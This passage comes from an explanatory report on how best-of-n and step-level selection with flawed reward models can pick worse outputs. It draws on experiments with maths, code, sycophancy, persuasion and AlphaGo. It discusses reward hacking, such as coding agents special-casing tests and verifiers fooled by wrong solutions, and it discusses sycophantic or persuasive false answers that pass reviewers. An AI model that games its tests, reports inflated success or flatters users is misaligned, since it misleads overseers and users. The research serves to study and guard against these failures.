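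These results are puzzling because thin-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, yet researchers had already observed it in reward models. The search may have missed heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are not independent of the output's quality.

### Errors that vary more among bad outputs

A scorer can be unbiased at every level of quality and have thin-tailed errors, yet still cause selection to pick mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for outputs with utility below −1 or above 1, and it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre outputs in between. A mediocre output with an error large enough to bring its score above 10 turns up about once in two million samples, compared with about once in 10^23 for an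 output whose true utility is above 10, so in practice every output that scores above 10 is mediocre.

As the bar rises, average utility in this example approaches 1, not the base average of zero that Kwa and colleagues give as the limit. Among the mediocre outputs, those with higher utility need a smaller error to pass the bar. This advantage grows as the bar rises, until almost all the outputs that pass are near the top of the mediocre range. Average utility still stalls at a modest level. If the scorer is instead noisy only for outputs with utility between −3 and −1, the limit is −1, which is below the base average.

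Gui and colleagues assume that utility is bounded and the scorer's errors are normally distributed. They prove that if the standard deviation of the error depends continuously on utility and is largest at a single utility level, the winner's average utility approaches that level as n grows. The winners therefore end up worse than typical samples whenever the outputs with the noisiest scores are worse than average.

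The probability density of a normal error of size s with standard deviation σ falls like exp(−s²/2σ²). A larger σ changes this exponent by an amount proportional to s². A higher utility reduces the error needed to reach a given score, which changes the exponent by an amount proportional to s. For large enough s, a difference in σ therefore outweighs any fixed difference in utility.

Gui and colleagues simulated the bad case, with utility spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and the scorer's largest errors on the lowest-utility samples. In four of six settings, the average utility of the selected samples had started to fall by the time n reached 512. The largest fall was 1.94, which left the selected samples worse than typical ones. In one of the four settings, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

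### Correct and incorrect outputs competing for the top score

Yano and colleagues estimate how many candidates it takes before the best-scoring incorrect output catches up with the best-scoring correct one. Suppose that correct outputs' scores are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and that incorrect outputs' scores are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. If correct outputs score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect maximum starts lower and climbs faster. The two meet when

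μc + σc·√(2·log n) = μw + σw·√(2·log n),

and solving for n gives the turnover point

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is exp(2), or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is exp(8), or about 3,000, and if they differ by 0.1, it is about 5 × 10^21, which no developer will reach. Two scorers that favor correct outputs by the same average margin can therefore have very different safe limits. The formula is also hard to use with estimates, because small errors in its inputs can change the result a lot. A developer who measured the difference in standard deviations as 0.30 when it was really 0.25 would calculate n* as about 260 rather than 3,000.

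Yano and colleagues present n* only as a rough scale for the optimum. It ignores the share of outputs that are correct, and its approximation for the maximum score is poor when n is small. Suppose half of typical samples are correct, correct outputs score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct outputs and 1.5 for incorrect ones. By direct calculation, the chance that the top-scoring output is correct peaks at about 65% when n = 5, close to the formula's value of 7. By n = 100 it has fallen to about 45%, below the 50% chance for a single unselected sample.

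In this model, going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one more than half the time. This is close to what a pairwise accuracy test of a reward model measures. With normal scores, the outcome for very large n depends instead on whether correct or incorrect outputs have the larger standard deviation in their scores, and the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal. Together, these two conditions give the same four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues list. In the earlier example with normal errors, both groups have the same standard deviation and correct outputs have the higher mean, so more candidates always help.

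Yano and colleagues scored thousands of responses per problem with real reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had larger variance. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, selecting from ever larger batches would eventually reduce accuracy in those cases, although n* could be far larger than any batch size in use.

### When a flawed scorer does no harm

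Some scoring errors don't affect which candidate wins. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every output's true utility. The ranking stays correct, so best-of-n always picks the best candidate. The same error does affect threshold filtering, because a positive constant lets worse outputs pass a fixed threshold.

Selection can also be safe when errors are thin-tailed and don't depend on quality, in the sense that extra candidates don't lower average utility. But error still accumulates in the winners' scores. If utility has a ceiling and the errors are normal, the winners approach the best possible quality as n grows, and from then on almost every further rise in the score is error. The winner may be excellent and its score still badly inflated, so an overseer shouldn't treat that score as an estimate of quality.

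A good average can also make it easy to miss a change in rare behaviour. In the running example, average utility keeps improving up to n = 16 while special-casing patches become steadily more common.

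## What selection has picked out in experiments

Extra candidates can help or harm, depending on the model and the scorer, so researchers have to measure the effect. They need a standard of true utility that is practical to apply to thousands of outputs. Most therefore use maths or programming problems with checkable answers, and some use a large reward model in place of human judges.

To measure best-of-n at several values of n, researchers usually draw one large pool of candidates per prompt instead of sampling again for each n. They score every candidate and calculate how often each would win in a random subset of size n. In a pool of 32, for example, a random subset of eight contains the top-scoring candidate a quarter of the time, and that candidate wins whenever it appears. The estimate gets noisier as n approaches the size of the pool, because only a few candidates per prompt can then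 win. The method also can't estimate results for n larger than the pool, so researchers with 32 candidates per prompt can't detect a failure that begins at n = 100.

### Maths solutions

In an early study of maths problems, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that selection had a large benefit, but a limited one. They used GSM8K, their own set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then used those labels to train a verifier, a model that predicts the probability that a solution is correct. On each test problem, the system sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

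With enough training data, selection by a verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but it did not help when there was little training data. The baseline was a single solution written at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The model wrote the candidates at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied.

For a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Their labels were known to count a solution with faulty reasoning as correct if its final answer was correct. The test used the same standard, so choosing such solutions could not have lowered the measured accuracy. The fall must have come from solutions with wrong final answers that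 the verifier scored highest.

Another of their results suggests why the verifier could make such mistakes. A large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than a small one with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifier may often have relied on coarse heuristics to tell a given model's solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly.

Accuracy also rises and then falls in newer models as more responses are sampled. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with the OASST reward model. They tested GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

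| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On one of the GSM8K problems, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 responses. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, which is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The top-ranked response sets out numbered steps and defines its variables, but it takes half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400 and arrives at 50. It also omits the required final-answer line. On another problem, a short, correct solution in the requested format ranked 976th out of 1,000.

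Yu and colleagues conclude that reward models can mistake verbosity for quality. Two examples are too few to tell how often this happens, and the missing final line suggests another possible cause for the falling accuracy. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few options, so even random guesses would score far above 1.7%. The winners on that benchmark may often have failed to state an answer in a form the grading program could read. Selection would still have failed, since typical responses did better, but the low score would not mean that the winners' reasoning was almost always wrong.

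Other maths experiments found no clear decline in accuracy. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four open reward models. Across the eight combinations of benchmark and reward model, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points from the best n to n = 256, and no fall was statistically significant. With the strongest reward model on MATH-500, accuracy was highest at n = 256, and the top 1% of answers by score were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be correct than the average answer.

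Both studies used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. When it selected from Qwen's answers, accuracy peaked at n = 12 and then stayed almost flat. When it selected from Llama's answers, Yu and colleagues observed a clear rise and fall in accuracy. The prompts and grading also differed, so the base model may not fully explain the different results. Still, a value of n that is safe for a reward model in one system may not be safe in another.

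Changing the scorer's input can also make selection fail. Gui and colleagues gave the reward models the answers without the questions, formatted as if a user had written them. With the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500, the best n fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6.0 points between n = 4 and n = 256. The highest-scoring answers were now shorter than the others, contained fewer equations and less often marked a final answer, so this scorer was not simply rewarding length.

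When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" but kept the normal chat format, the significant decline disappeared, so the missing question was not enough to explain the failure. They regard the changed chat format as an important possible cause. A developer could make the same formatting mistake when connecting a reward model to a system, and the candidates would still look normal.

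Yano and colleagues ran the largest of these maths studies, and its results are the most varied. They used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, mostly from maths benchmarks but also from programming contests. They scored the responses with six reward models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. As n grew, the chance that the batch contained at least one correct response rose quickly, but the accuracy of the selected responses often improved slowly, levelled off or fell. Declines were particularly common with one of the six reward models, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. A high ranking therefore did not guarantee that selection would keep improving accuracy at large n.

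### Large reward models in place of people

Most uses of language models have no answer key, and asking people to judge thousands of outputs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then had a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generate responses to a broad range of instructions, and used the proxies to select among the responses.

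Gold scores first rose with n and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence that the standard best-of-n formula gives for n. The average gold score, measured from the base model's average, is then

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice as large and the KL divergence four times as large.

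These steps in KL divergence correspond to very large steps in n. Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 32, where the KL divergence is 2.5 nats. According to the formula, eight candidates give 91% of the maximum gain, and 1,000 candidates give 71%. The gain disappears only at about n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is 10 nats. Under this formula, a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three would lose very little average quality.

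Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000. Its prediction held, which is much better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards. Both constants also changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the highest gold score for proxies of different sizes. Extrapolating from small n worked for gold scores but underestimated how high proxy scores would go.

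More training data for the proxy generally produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues also generated responses with a 6-billion-parameter model instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from selection because its typical responses were already better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. In this experiment, a more capable base model did not lead to faster overoptimisation.

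Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors would not cause this rise and fall, so the proxies must have made errors of some other kind. The experiment can't show what those errors looked like to a reader. It also misses the gold model's errors, because a response that the gold model wrongly scores highly would count as a success.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with weaker scorers. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences, AlpacaRM, supplied the gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained the proxies, which had only 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with accurate labels and some with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They then applied each proxy to 800 prompts.

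In some runs the gold score rose and then collapsed. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best not to select. These failures are unsurprising because the proxies were small and the labels noisy, and they don't show how often a developer with a good reward model would have the same problem.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested the effect of building an error into a scorer. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scorer accurate except at the top of its range, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When this reversal covered the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule beat best-of-n by 10% in average true reward from about n = 50. At that n, best-of-n picks a response from the top 5% in 92% of cases. An error in a small part of the ranking can therefore make best-of-n worse than a softer rule, but the researchers chose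 this error themselves, so the result isn't evidence that real scorers make it.

### An audit of 65 combinations of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues tested how common such failures are by applying 13 reward models to five public benchmarks, for a total of 65 combinations. The benchmarks cover maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs, with about 500 prompts each. Four base models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, supplied 32 responses per prompt.

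For each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the share of correct responses among the four that the reward model scored highest with the share among all 32. The top four were correct less often in only six of the 65 cases, all on MBPP+, the Python benchmark.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Fall in correctness by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |
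| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |

The table fits the earlier result that a second candidate improves accuracy exactly when a random correct output outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With the four reward models that ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, selection lowered accuracy from the second candidate onward. With the other two, which ranked pairs slightly better than chance, accuracy peaked at n = 2.

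How common overoptimisation appears depends on how it is defined. If it requires a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, the rate was one in 65, and the only case was Eurus-7B. Counting only such peaks would miss Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, which did clear harm from the start. The evidence is weaker for the two smallest falls in the table, where the gains from limiting n were not statistically significant after correcting for the many combinations tested.

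These failures would have been easy to detect without looking at the top scores, because all six reward models were close to chance, or worse, at ranking pairs of programs. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each combination in half, using one half to choose a limit on n and the other to check whether the limit improved on n = 32. The limit was clearly better in nine of 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+ and one on the science benchmark.

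They then compared how well the statistic based on the top four responses and the reward model's plain ranking accuracy predicted those nine cases. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a predictor assigns more risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. It was 0.983 for the top-four statistic and 0.972 for ranking accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance. Average precision, which is more sensitive to how well a predictor picks out rare cases, was 0.825 for the top-four statistic and 0.747 for ranking accuracy, but nine positive cases are too few to estimate either figure well.

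Checking ranking accuracy can still miss a bad scorer. In one of the earlier simulations, a scorer ranked pairs well but picked worse-than-typical winners. The audit contains no real example of this, perhaps because it is rare or because 32 candidates per prompt are too few to expose it. The audit's base models all date from 2024, so the rates may be different for current systems.

Selection usually helped within the audit's range. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four responses were correct at least as often as the average response. Compared with always using n = 32, limiting n wherever the first half of the prompts showed a warning sign raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points over the six with negative results. Because the harm was rare, a single average over all the tasks would hide how large it was where it occurred.

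Averages over base models can hide it too. The four Python programs by Llama 3 8B that Eurus-7B ranked highest were 13.0 points more likely to be correct than Llama's average program. The four it ranked highest from Claude 3 Haiku were 12.7 points less likely to be correct than Haiku's average program, and correctness fell by 17.8 points from its peak to n = 32. In the other five negative cases, too, the result was positive for some base models and negative for others. A developer who changes the base model but keeps the reward model therefore can't assume that the same n is still safe.

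Gui and colleagues also examined the incorrect programs that received high scores. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to describe what it does. They were 13 percentage points more likely to come with text outside the code block, and 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions, which are lines that check the code's behaviour. These correlations don't prove that these features raised the scores. They do suggest that the high-scoring incorrect programs were polished, so a reviewer would have to check them for correctness rather than just look for sloppy code.

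The programs in MBPP+ are short functions, and the reward models in the audit were not built specifically to check code. Coding agents write longer patches and often select them with tests or specialised verifiers. The solve rates in the earlier SWE-bench Verified comparison measure how often the winners pass the benchmark's tests, not whether they contain other rare behaviour that matters to an overseer, such as special-casing the tests.

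### Sycophantic answers

Selection can change properties other than correctness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They scored the responses with the preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

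Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset that had helped to train this scorer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which response people preferred, so the scorer might favour flattery. But people also tended to prefer truthful responses, other things being equal, which made the net effect of selection hard to predict.

Selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. As n rose from 1 to 32, the selected responses became less likely to change a factual answer to fit a user's stated guess, and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The second behavior became more common, however, when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning against the same preference model. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to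 use best-of-n results to predict what training with the same scorer will do.

Even where selection reduced sycophancy, it could have reduced it further. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers, and a reply in which the assistant agreed, to the text that the preference model read. The model then consistently chose less sycophantic responses from the same 32 candidates.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues instructed the helpful-only model to agree with the user's false belief, sampled 4,096 responses per misconception, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Selection again reduced sycophancy, but on the hardest misconceptions the selected response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always scored truthful responses higher would have reduced this to about 25%.

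The 25% are cases where none of the 4,096 responses corrected the user, so no scorer could have found a truthful one. So in roughly half of the hardest cases, at least one truthful response was available and the preference model chose a sycophantic one. Claude 2 judged which responses were truthful, and it may have made some mistakes on the hardest items, since the researchers defined difficulty by how likely Claude 2 thought each misconception was to be true. The candidates were much more sycophantic than a normal model's responses would be, so these rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. They do show that a scorer can improve on typical samples and still miss much better ones in the same batch.

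### Whether people can judge the winners

Reviewers can catch a scorer's mistakes only if they can recognise a bad response that the scorer has picked. Sharma and colleagues tested this on the same misconceptions. For each one, they used best-of-4,096 selection to find a convincing response that agreed with the false belief. Five crowd-workers, who had no internet access or other way to check facts, then compared it with a truthful response that corrected the user and explained why.

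The crowd-workers usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The Claude 2 preference model had a similar weakness. On the hardest items, it chose the sycophantic response over a truthful response with an explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful response was a brief correction with no explanation, the model chose the sycophantic one 95% of the time.

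The experiment tests people under difficult conditions, since the crowd-workers could not look anything up and the false response had ranked first out of 4,096. But it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because they did not judge unselected sycophantic responses, which might have been nearly as hard to reject. They also always saw a truthful alternative, whereas a reviewer of a best-of-n system normally sees only the selected response.

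*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares two ways of helping a judge choose the right answer to a question. In a debate, two models argue for different answers. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. The experiments used best-of-n to select the arguments most likely to persuade the judge. This made models more persuasive than having them criticise and rewrite their own arguments.

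Selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Accuracy fell in consultancies because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from selection than those arguing for right ones. The paper's explanation is that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

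Suppose, using invented figures, that consultants convince the judge 85% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. The judge then rejects 60% of wrong claims, so if both cases are equally common, the judge is correct 72.5% of the time. If selection raises the two rates to 90% and 60%, the judge accepts more true claims but is correct only 65% of the time. Accuracy falls even though the scorer works as intended and selects more persuasive arguments.

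Reviewing one selected patch along with the model's explanation of it is closer to consultancy than to debate. The problem is more serious if the scorer rewards persuasive explanations. A scorer that runs tests does this only by accident, but one trained on human approval may well do it, because people approve of explanations that convince them.

Persuasive models can also affect people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Some of the models were further trained to persuade, and one technique used a reward model to pick replies from a set of candidates. The extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the models' instructions raised it by up to 27%.

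Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made. The methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. These methods appear to have worked by making the models present more information, and more of that information was false. One would expect this if a scorer rewards persuasion and nothing in the process rewards accuracy. However, the headline results combine several methods, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from selection among candidates.

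The experiments are also only indirect evidence about how well people judge what they read. They measured whether participants' opinions changed, and a person can change their mind while doubting some of the claims they read. To find out whether selection makes false claims harder to detect, researchers would have to ask participants to identify the false claims in both selected and unselected replies.

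## Selection at every step and training on selected outputs

The limit np applies when a system selects once, but many systems select repeatedly, which can move outputs much further from typical ones. An agent that needs T steps to finish a task can generate n complete runs and keep the best one, or it can compare n candidates at each step and continue from the best. Developers can also repeat selection by training a model on its own selected outputs and then selecting from the new model.

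### Whole runs and single steps

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes two standard methods for reasoning problems, best-of-n and beam search. Beam search writes several continuations of each partial solution, scores them, drops the lower-scoring ones and repeats. It needs a *process reward model*, which can score unfinished solutions. The simplest version keeps only one partial solution at each step.

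Choosing among n whole runs of T steps takes about as much compute as choosing among n candidates at each step, because the model generates nT steps either way. The density ratio of a complete run cannot exceed n when the system chooses among whole runs, but it can reach n^T when the system chooses at each step. This is because the base probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, and step-level selection can multiply each of these factors by up to n.

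Suppose a coding agent opens the test file, runs only the failing test, prints the value that the test expects, writes a function that returns this value as a placeholder, and marks the task as finished. Together these five steps special-case the test. If each has probability 1/4 given the ones before it, then without selection, the agent completes all five in an average of one in 1,024 runs.

If the system draws four candidates for each step and the scorer always gives the highest score to the step in this sequence, the agent takes each step with probability 1 − (3/4)^4, or 68%, and completes all five about 15% of the time. If the system instead chooses among four whole runs, the agent completes the sequence only about 0.4% of the time, even if the scorer ranks it above every other. Reaching 15% would take about 166 whole runs.

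A reviewer who checked the steps one at a time would find little to object to, since the unselected agent takes each of them a quarter of the time. Selection mainly changes how often all five occur together. Developers use step-level selection because the same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. If the five steps were the lines of a correct proof, the model would find the proof 150 times as often with selection as without it.

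Much of the difference again does not show up in KL divergence. By the best-of-n formula, five successive choices among four candidates add up to at most 3.18 nats, almost the same as one choice among 64 whole runs. But choosing among 64 runs can produce the special-casing run at most 6% of the time.

### Which behaviours gain most

Step-level selection most affects behaviour that takes several steps, all of which the scorer favours. The table compares four behaviours in a five-step task with n = 4, assuming the scorer always prefers the behaviour.

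| Behaviour | No selection | Best of 4 whole runs | Best of 4 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps in a row, each with probability 1/2 | 3.1% | 11.9% | 72.4% |
| Five steps in a row, each with probability 1/4 | 0.10% | 0.39% | 14.9% |
| Five steps in a row, each with probability 1/10 | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.48% |
| One rare step, with probability 1/1,024 at each of five points | 0.49% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

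The density ratio grows as the individual steps become rarer. It is 23 for steps with probability 1/2 and 481 for steps with probability 1/10, and it approaches 1,024 as the probability approaches zero. But a sequence of very rare steps is so unlikely to begin with that it remains uncommon even after a large increase, so only sequences of common steps can come to make up most of what the agent does.

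Selection raises the probability of a single rare step much less. If the model proposes the step with probability at most p each time, then nT proposals include it with probability at most nTp. An unselected run already has T opportunities to take the step, so selection adds a factor of at most about n. Choosing among whole runs gives the same result in the table because it also draws on 20 proposals.

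The value of p must hold in every situation the agent can reach, including those that are rare without selection. An agent that deletes a test once in 10,000 steps overall might do so once in 20 after failing the same test five times. If selection at earlier steps leads the agent into that situation more often, a rate measured on typical runs will be too low.

The scorer must also favour the whole sequence for the effect to compound. If it favoured only the last of the five steps in the special-casing example and scored the other four neutrally, the agent would complete the sequence 0.27% of the time. Process reward models can favour whole sequences because many predict how well the run will end. A scorer that overrates the final special-casing patch may therefore overrate each step towards it.

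### Search guided by a step-level scorer

Snell and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early comparison of best-of-n and step-level search in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* to answer 500 high-school competition maths problems. They first tried a process reward model trained on public human labels, but found its mistakes easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspected this was because the labels were for solutions written by GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2. They then trained a reward model on PaLM 2's own solutions, sampling several completions from each step to estimate how likely that step was to lead to a correct answer.

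In their beam search, the model wrote N candidates for the first step. The system kept the best N/M, sampled M continuations from each, and repeated this for up to 40 rounds. The density ratio of a T-step solution can reach N·M^(T−1), because each surviving partial solution gets M chances at the right continuation. With N = 256, M = 4 and ten steps, the limit is about 67 million, compared with 256 for best-of-n.

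Beam search did much better than best-of-n when the system could generate only a few candidates. Its advantage shrank as the number of candidates grew, and with many candidates it often did worse. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. A step that restates the previous one can't introduce a new mistake, which may be why the scorer rated such steps highly.

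The results depended heavily on problem difficulty. On the two easiest of five levels, more beam search lowered accuracy. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest problems no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the scorer has learned to reward. This fits the optimiser's curse, which is strongest when most candidates are equally good. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare enough that the model needs search to find them.

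Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, in which the model writes up to three further steps before the system scores the current one. This generally did worse than the other methods for the same amount of computation. They attribute this partly to stronger exploitation of the scorer, but lookahead also uses computation on steps it then discards, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

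More recent experiments also show that the benefit depends on the scorer. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including medicine and logic. They scored partial solutions either by how probable the model itself found the text or with Math-Shepherd, a trained process reward model. With a beam width of k, the search kept k partial solutions and chose among k² continuations at each step.

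| Model | Accuracy change at width 4, scored by text probability | Accuracy change at width 4, scored by Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast by the amount of noise in the scores. Suppose one continuation is correct, its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the scorer adds independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The best-scoring of the n − 1 incorrect continuations gets a bonus of roughly σ·√(2·log(n−1)) from being the luckiest of many. This bonus equals Δ when

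n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

They treat this as the largest number of candidates for which they expect search to help. A scorer with Δ/σ = 2.33 could support about 16 candidates, while one with a ratio near zero could support only two.

The formula shows how much a small improvement in the scorer can matter, but noise alone does not explain the losses. The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the system draws, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the batch grows. If that share stayed constant, independent normal errors with equal variance could not make the winner worse on average than a typical sample. The losses for Llama and Mistral therefore suggest that scoring by text probability systematically favoured worse steps. The experiments stopped at width 4, where each repetition of a single subject took about a week on one GPU, so they don't show at what width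 Math-Shepherd would begin to fail.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from wider beams for any kind of model it compared. Accuracy fell sharply beyond a beam size of two for the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B, and more gradually for models without special reasoning training. It levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. Beam search can rank partial outputs by text probability instead of a reward model's score, so this is evidence against wide beams in general rather than against process reward models.

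Applying these results to agents takes some care because an agent's step, unlike a discarded line of reasoning, may change a file or send a message. A system that selects at every step must therefore either judge each action before it happens or try every candidate in a copy of the environment. The AppWorld agent described earlier avoids this problem by rehearsing whole courses of action in a simulator. With 16 independent rehearsals, selection can make any planned behaviour at most 16 times as common, however many steps the plan contains.

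### AlphaGo's move 37

Searching at every step can lead a system to choose an improbable action, as it did with AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Google's post about the match, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game.

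That estimate presumably came from AlphaGo's *policy network*, a neural network that predicts human moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how an earlier version of AlphaGo used this network. The network trained on 30 million positions from games on a Go server and predicted 57% of expert moves in positions it had not seen. A second network, the *value network*, estimated who would win from a given position.

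AlphaGo chose each move by simulating many possible continuations. At each step, a simulation took the move with the highest sum of its average result in earlier simulations and an exploration bonus. AlphaGo based the results on the value network and on quick games played to the end. The bonus was proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. After the simulations, AlphaGo played the move they had visited most.

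A move that humans rarely play starts with a small bonus, but the bonuses of more popular moves shrink as the search visits them. A move with P = 30% and 3,000 visits has the same bonus as an unvisited move with P = 1 in 10,000. If the search then tries the unlikely move and it leads to good positions, its high average result brings it more visits, and it can overtake the moves that humans prefer. AlphaGo most likely chose Move 37 this way, although the program had changed since the version that Silver and colleagues describe.

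Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in 2015, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played the move. Lee says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which persuaded him that the program was creative.

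Most of these accounts come from Google or people who worked with DeepMind, but there is some independent support from a later program, KataGo. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's top choice was to exchange one pair of moves first and then play the same move.

AlphaGo's search resembles best-of-n in that one model assigns each action a probability and a separate evaluation determines which one is used. However, best-of-n can only choose an output that the model has drawn. Sampling moves from AlphaGo's policy network would take about 6,900 draws for an even chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 move at least once. A Go position has only about 250 legal moves, so AlphaGo's search could consider each one without having to sample it first, and the np limit doesn't apply to the search.

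AlphaGo's evaluation was also more reliable than most reward models. It averaged the results of many simulated continuations, and the rules of Go determine who wins. No such rule determines whether a long answer is honest or a patch is maintainable. Move 37 therefore illustrates that selection can find an excellent action that experts would reject, but it isn't evidence that a surprising action chosen by a flawed scorer is likely to be excellent.

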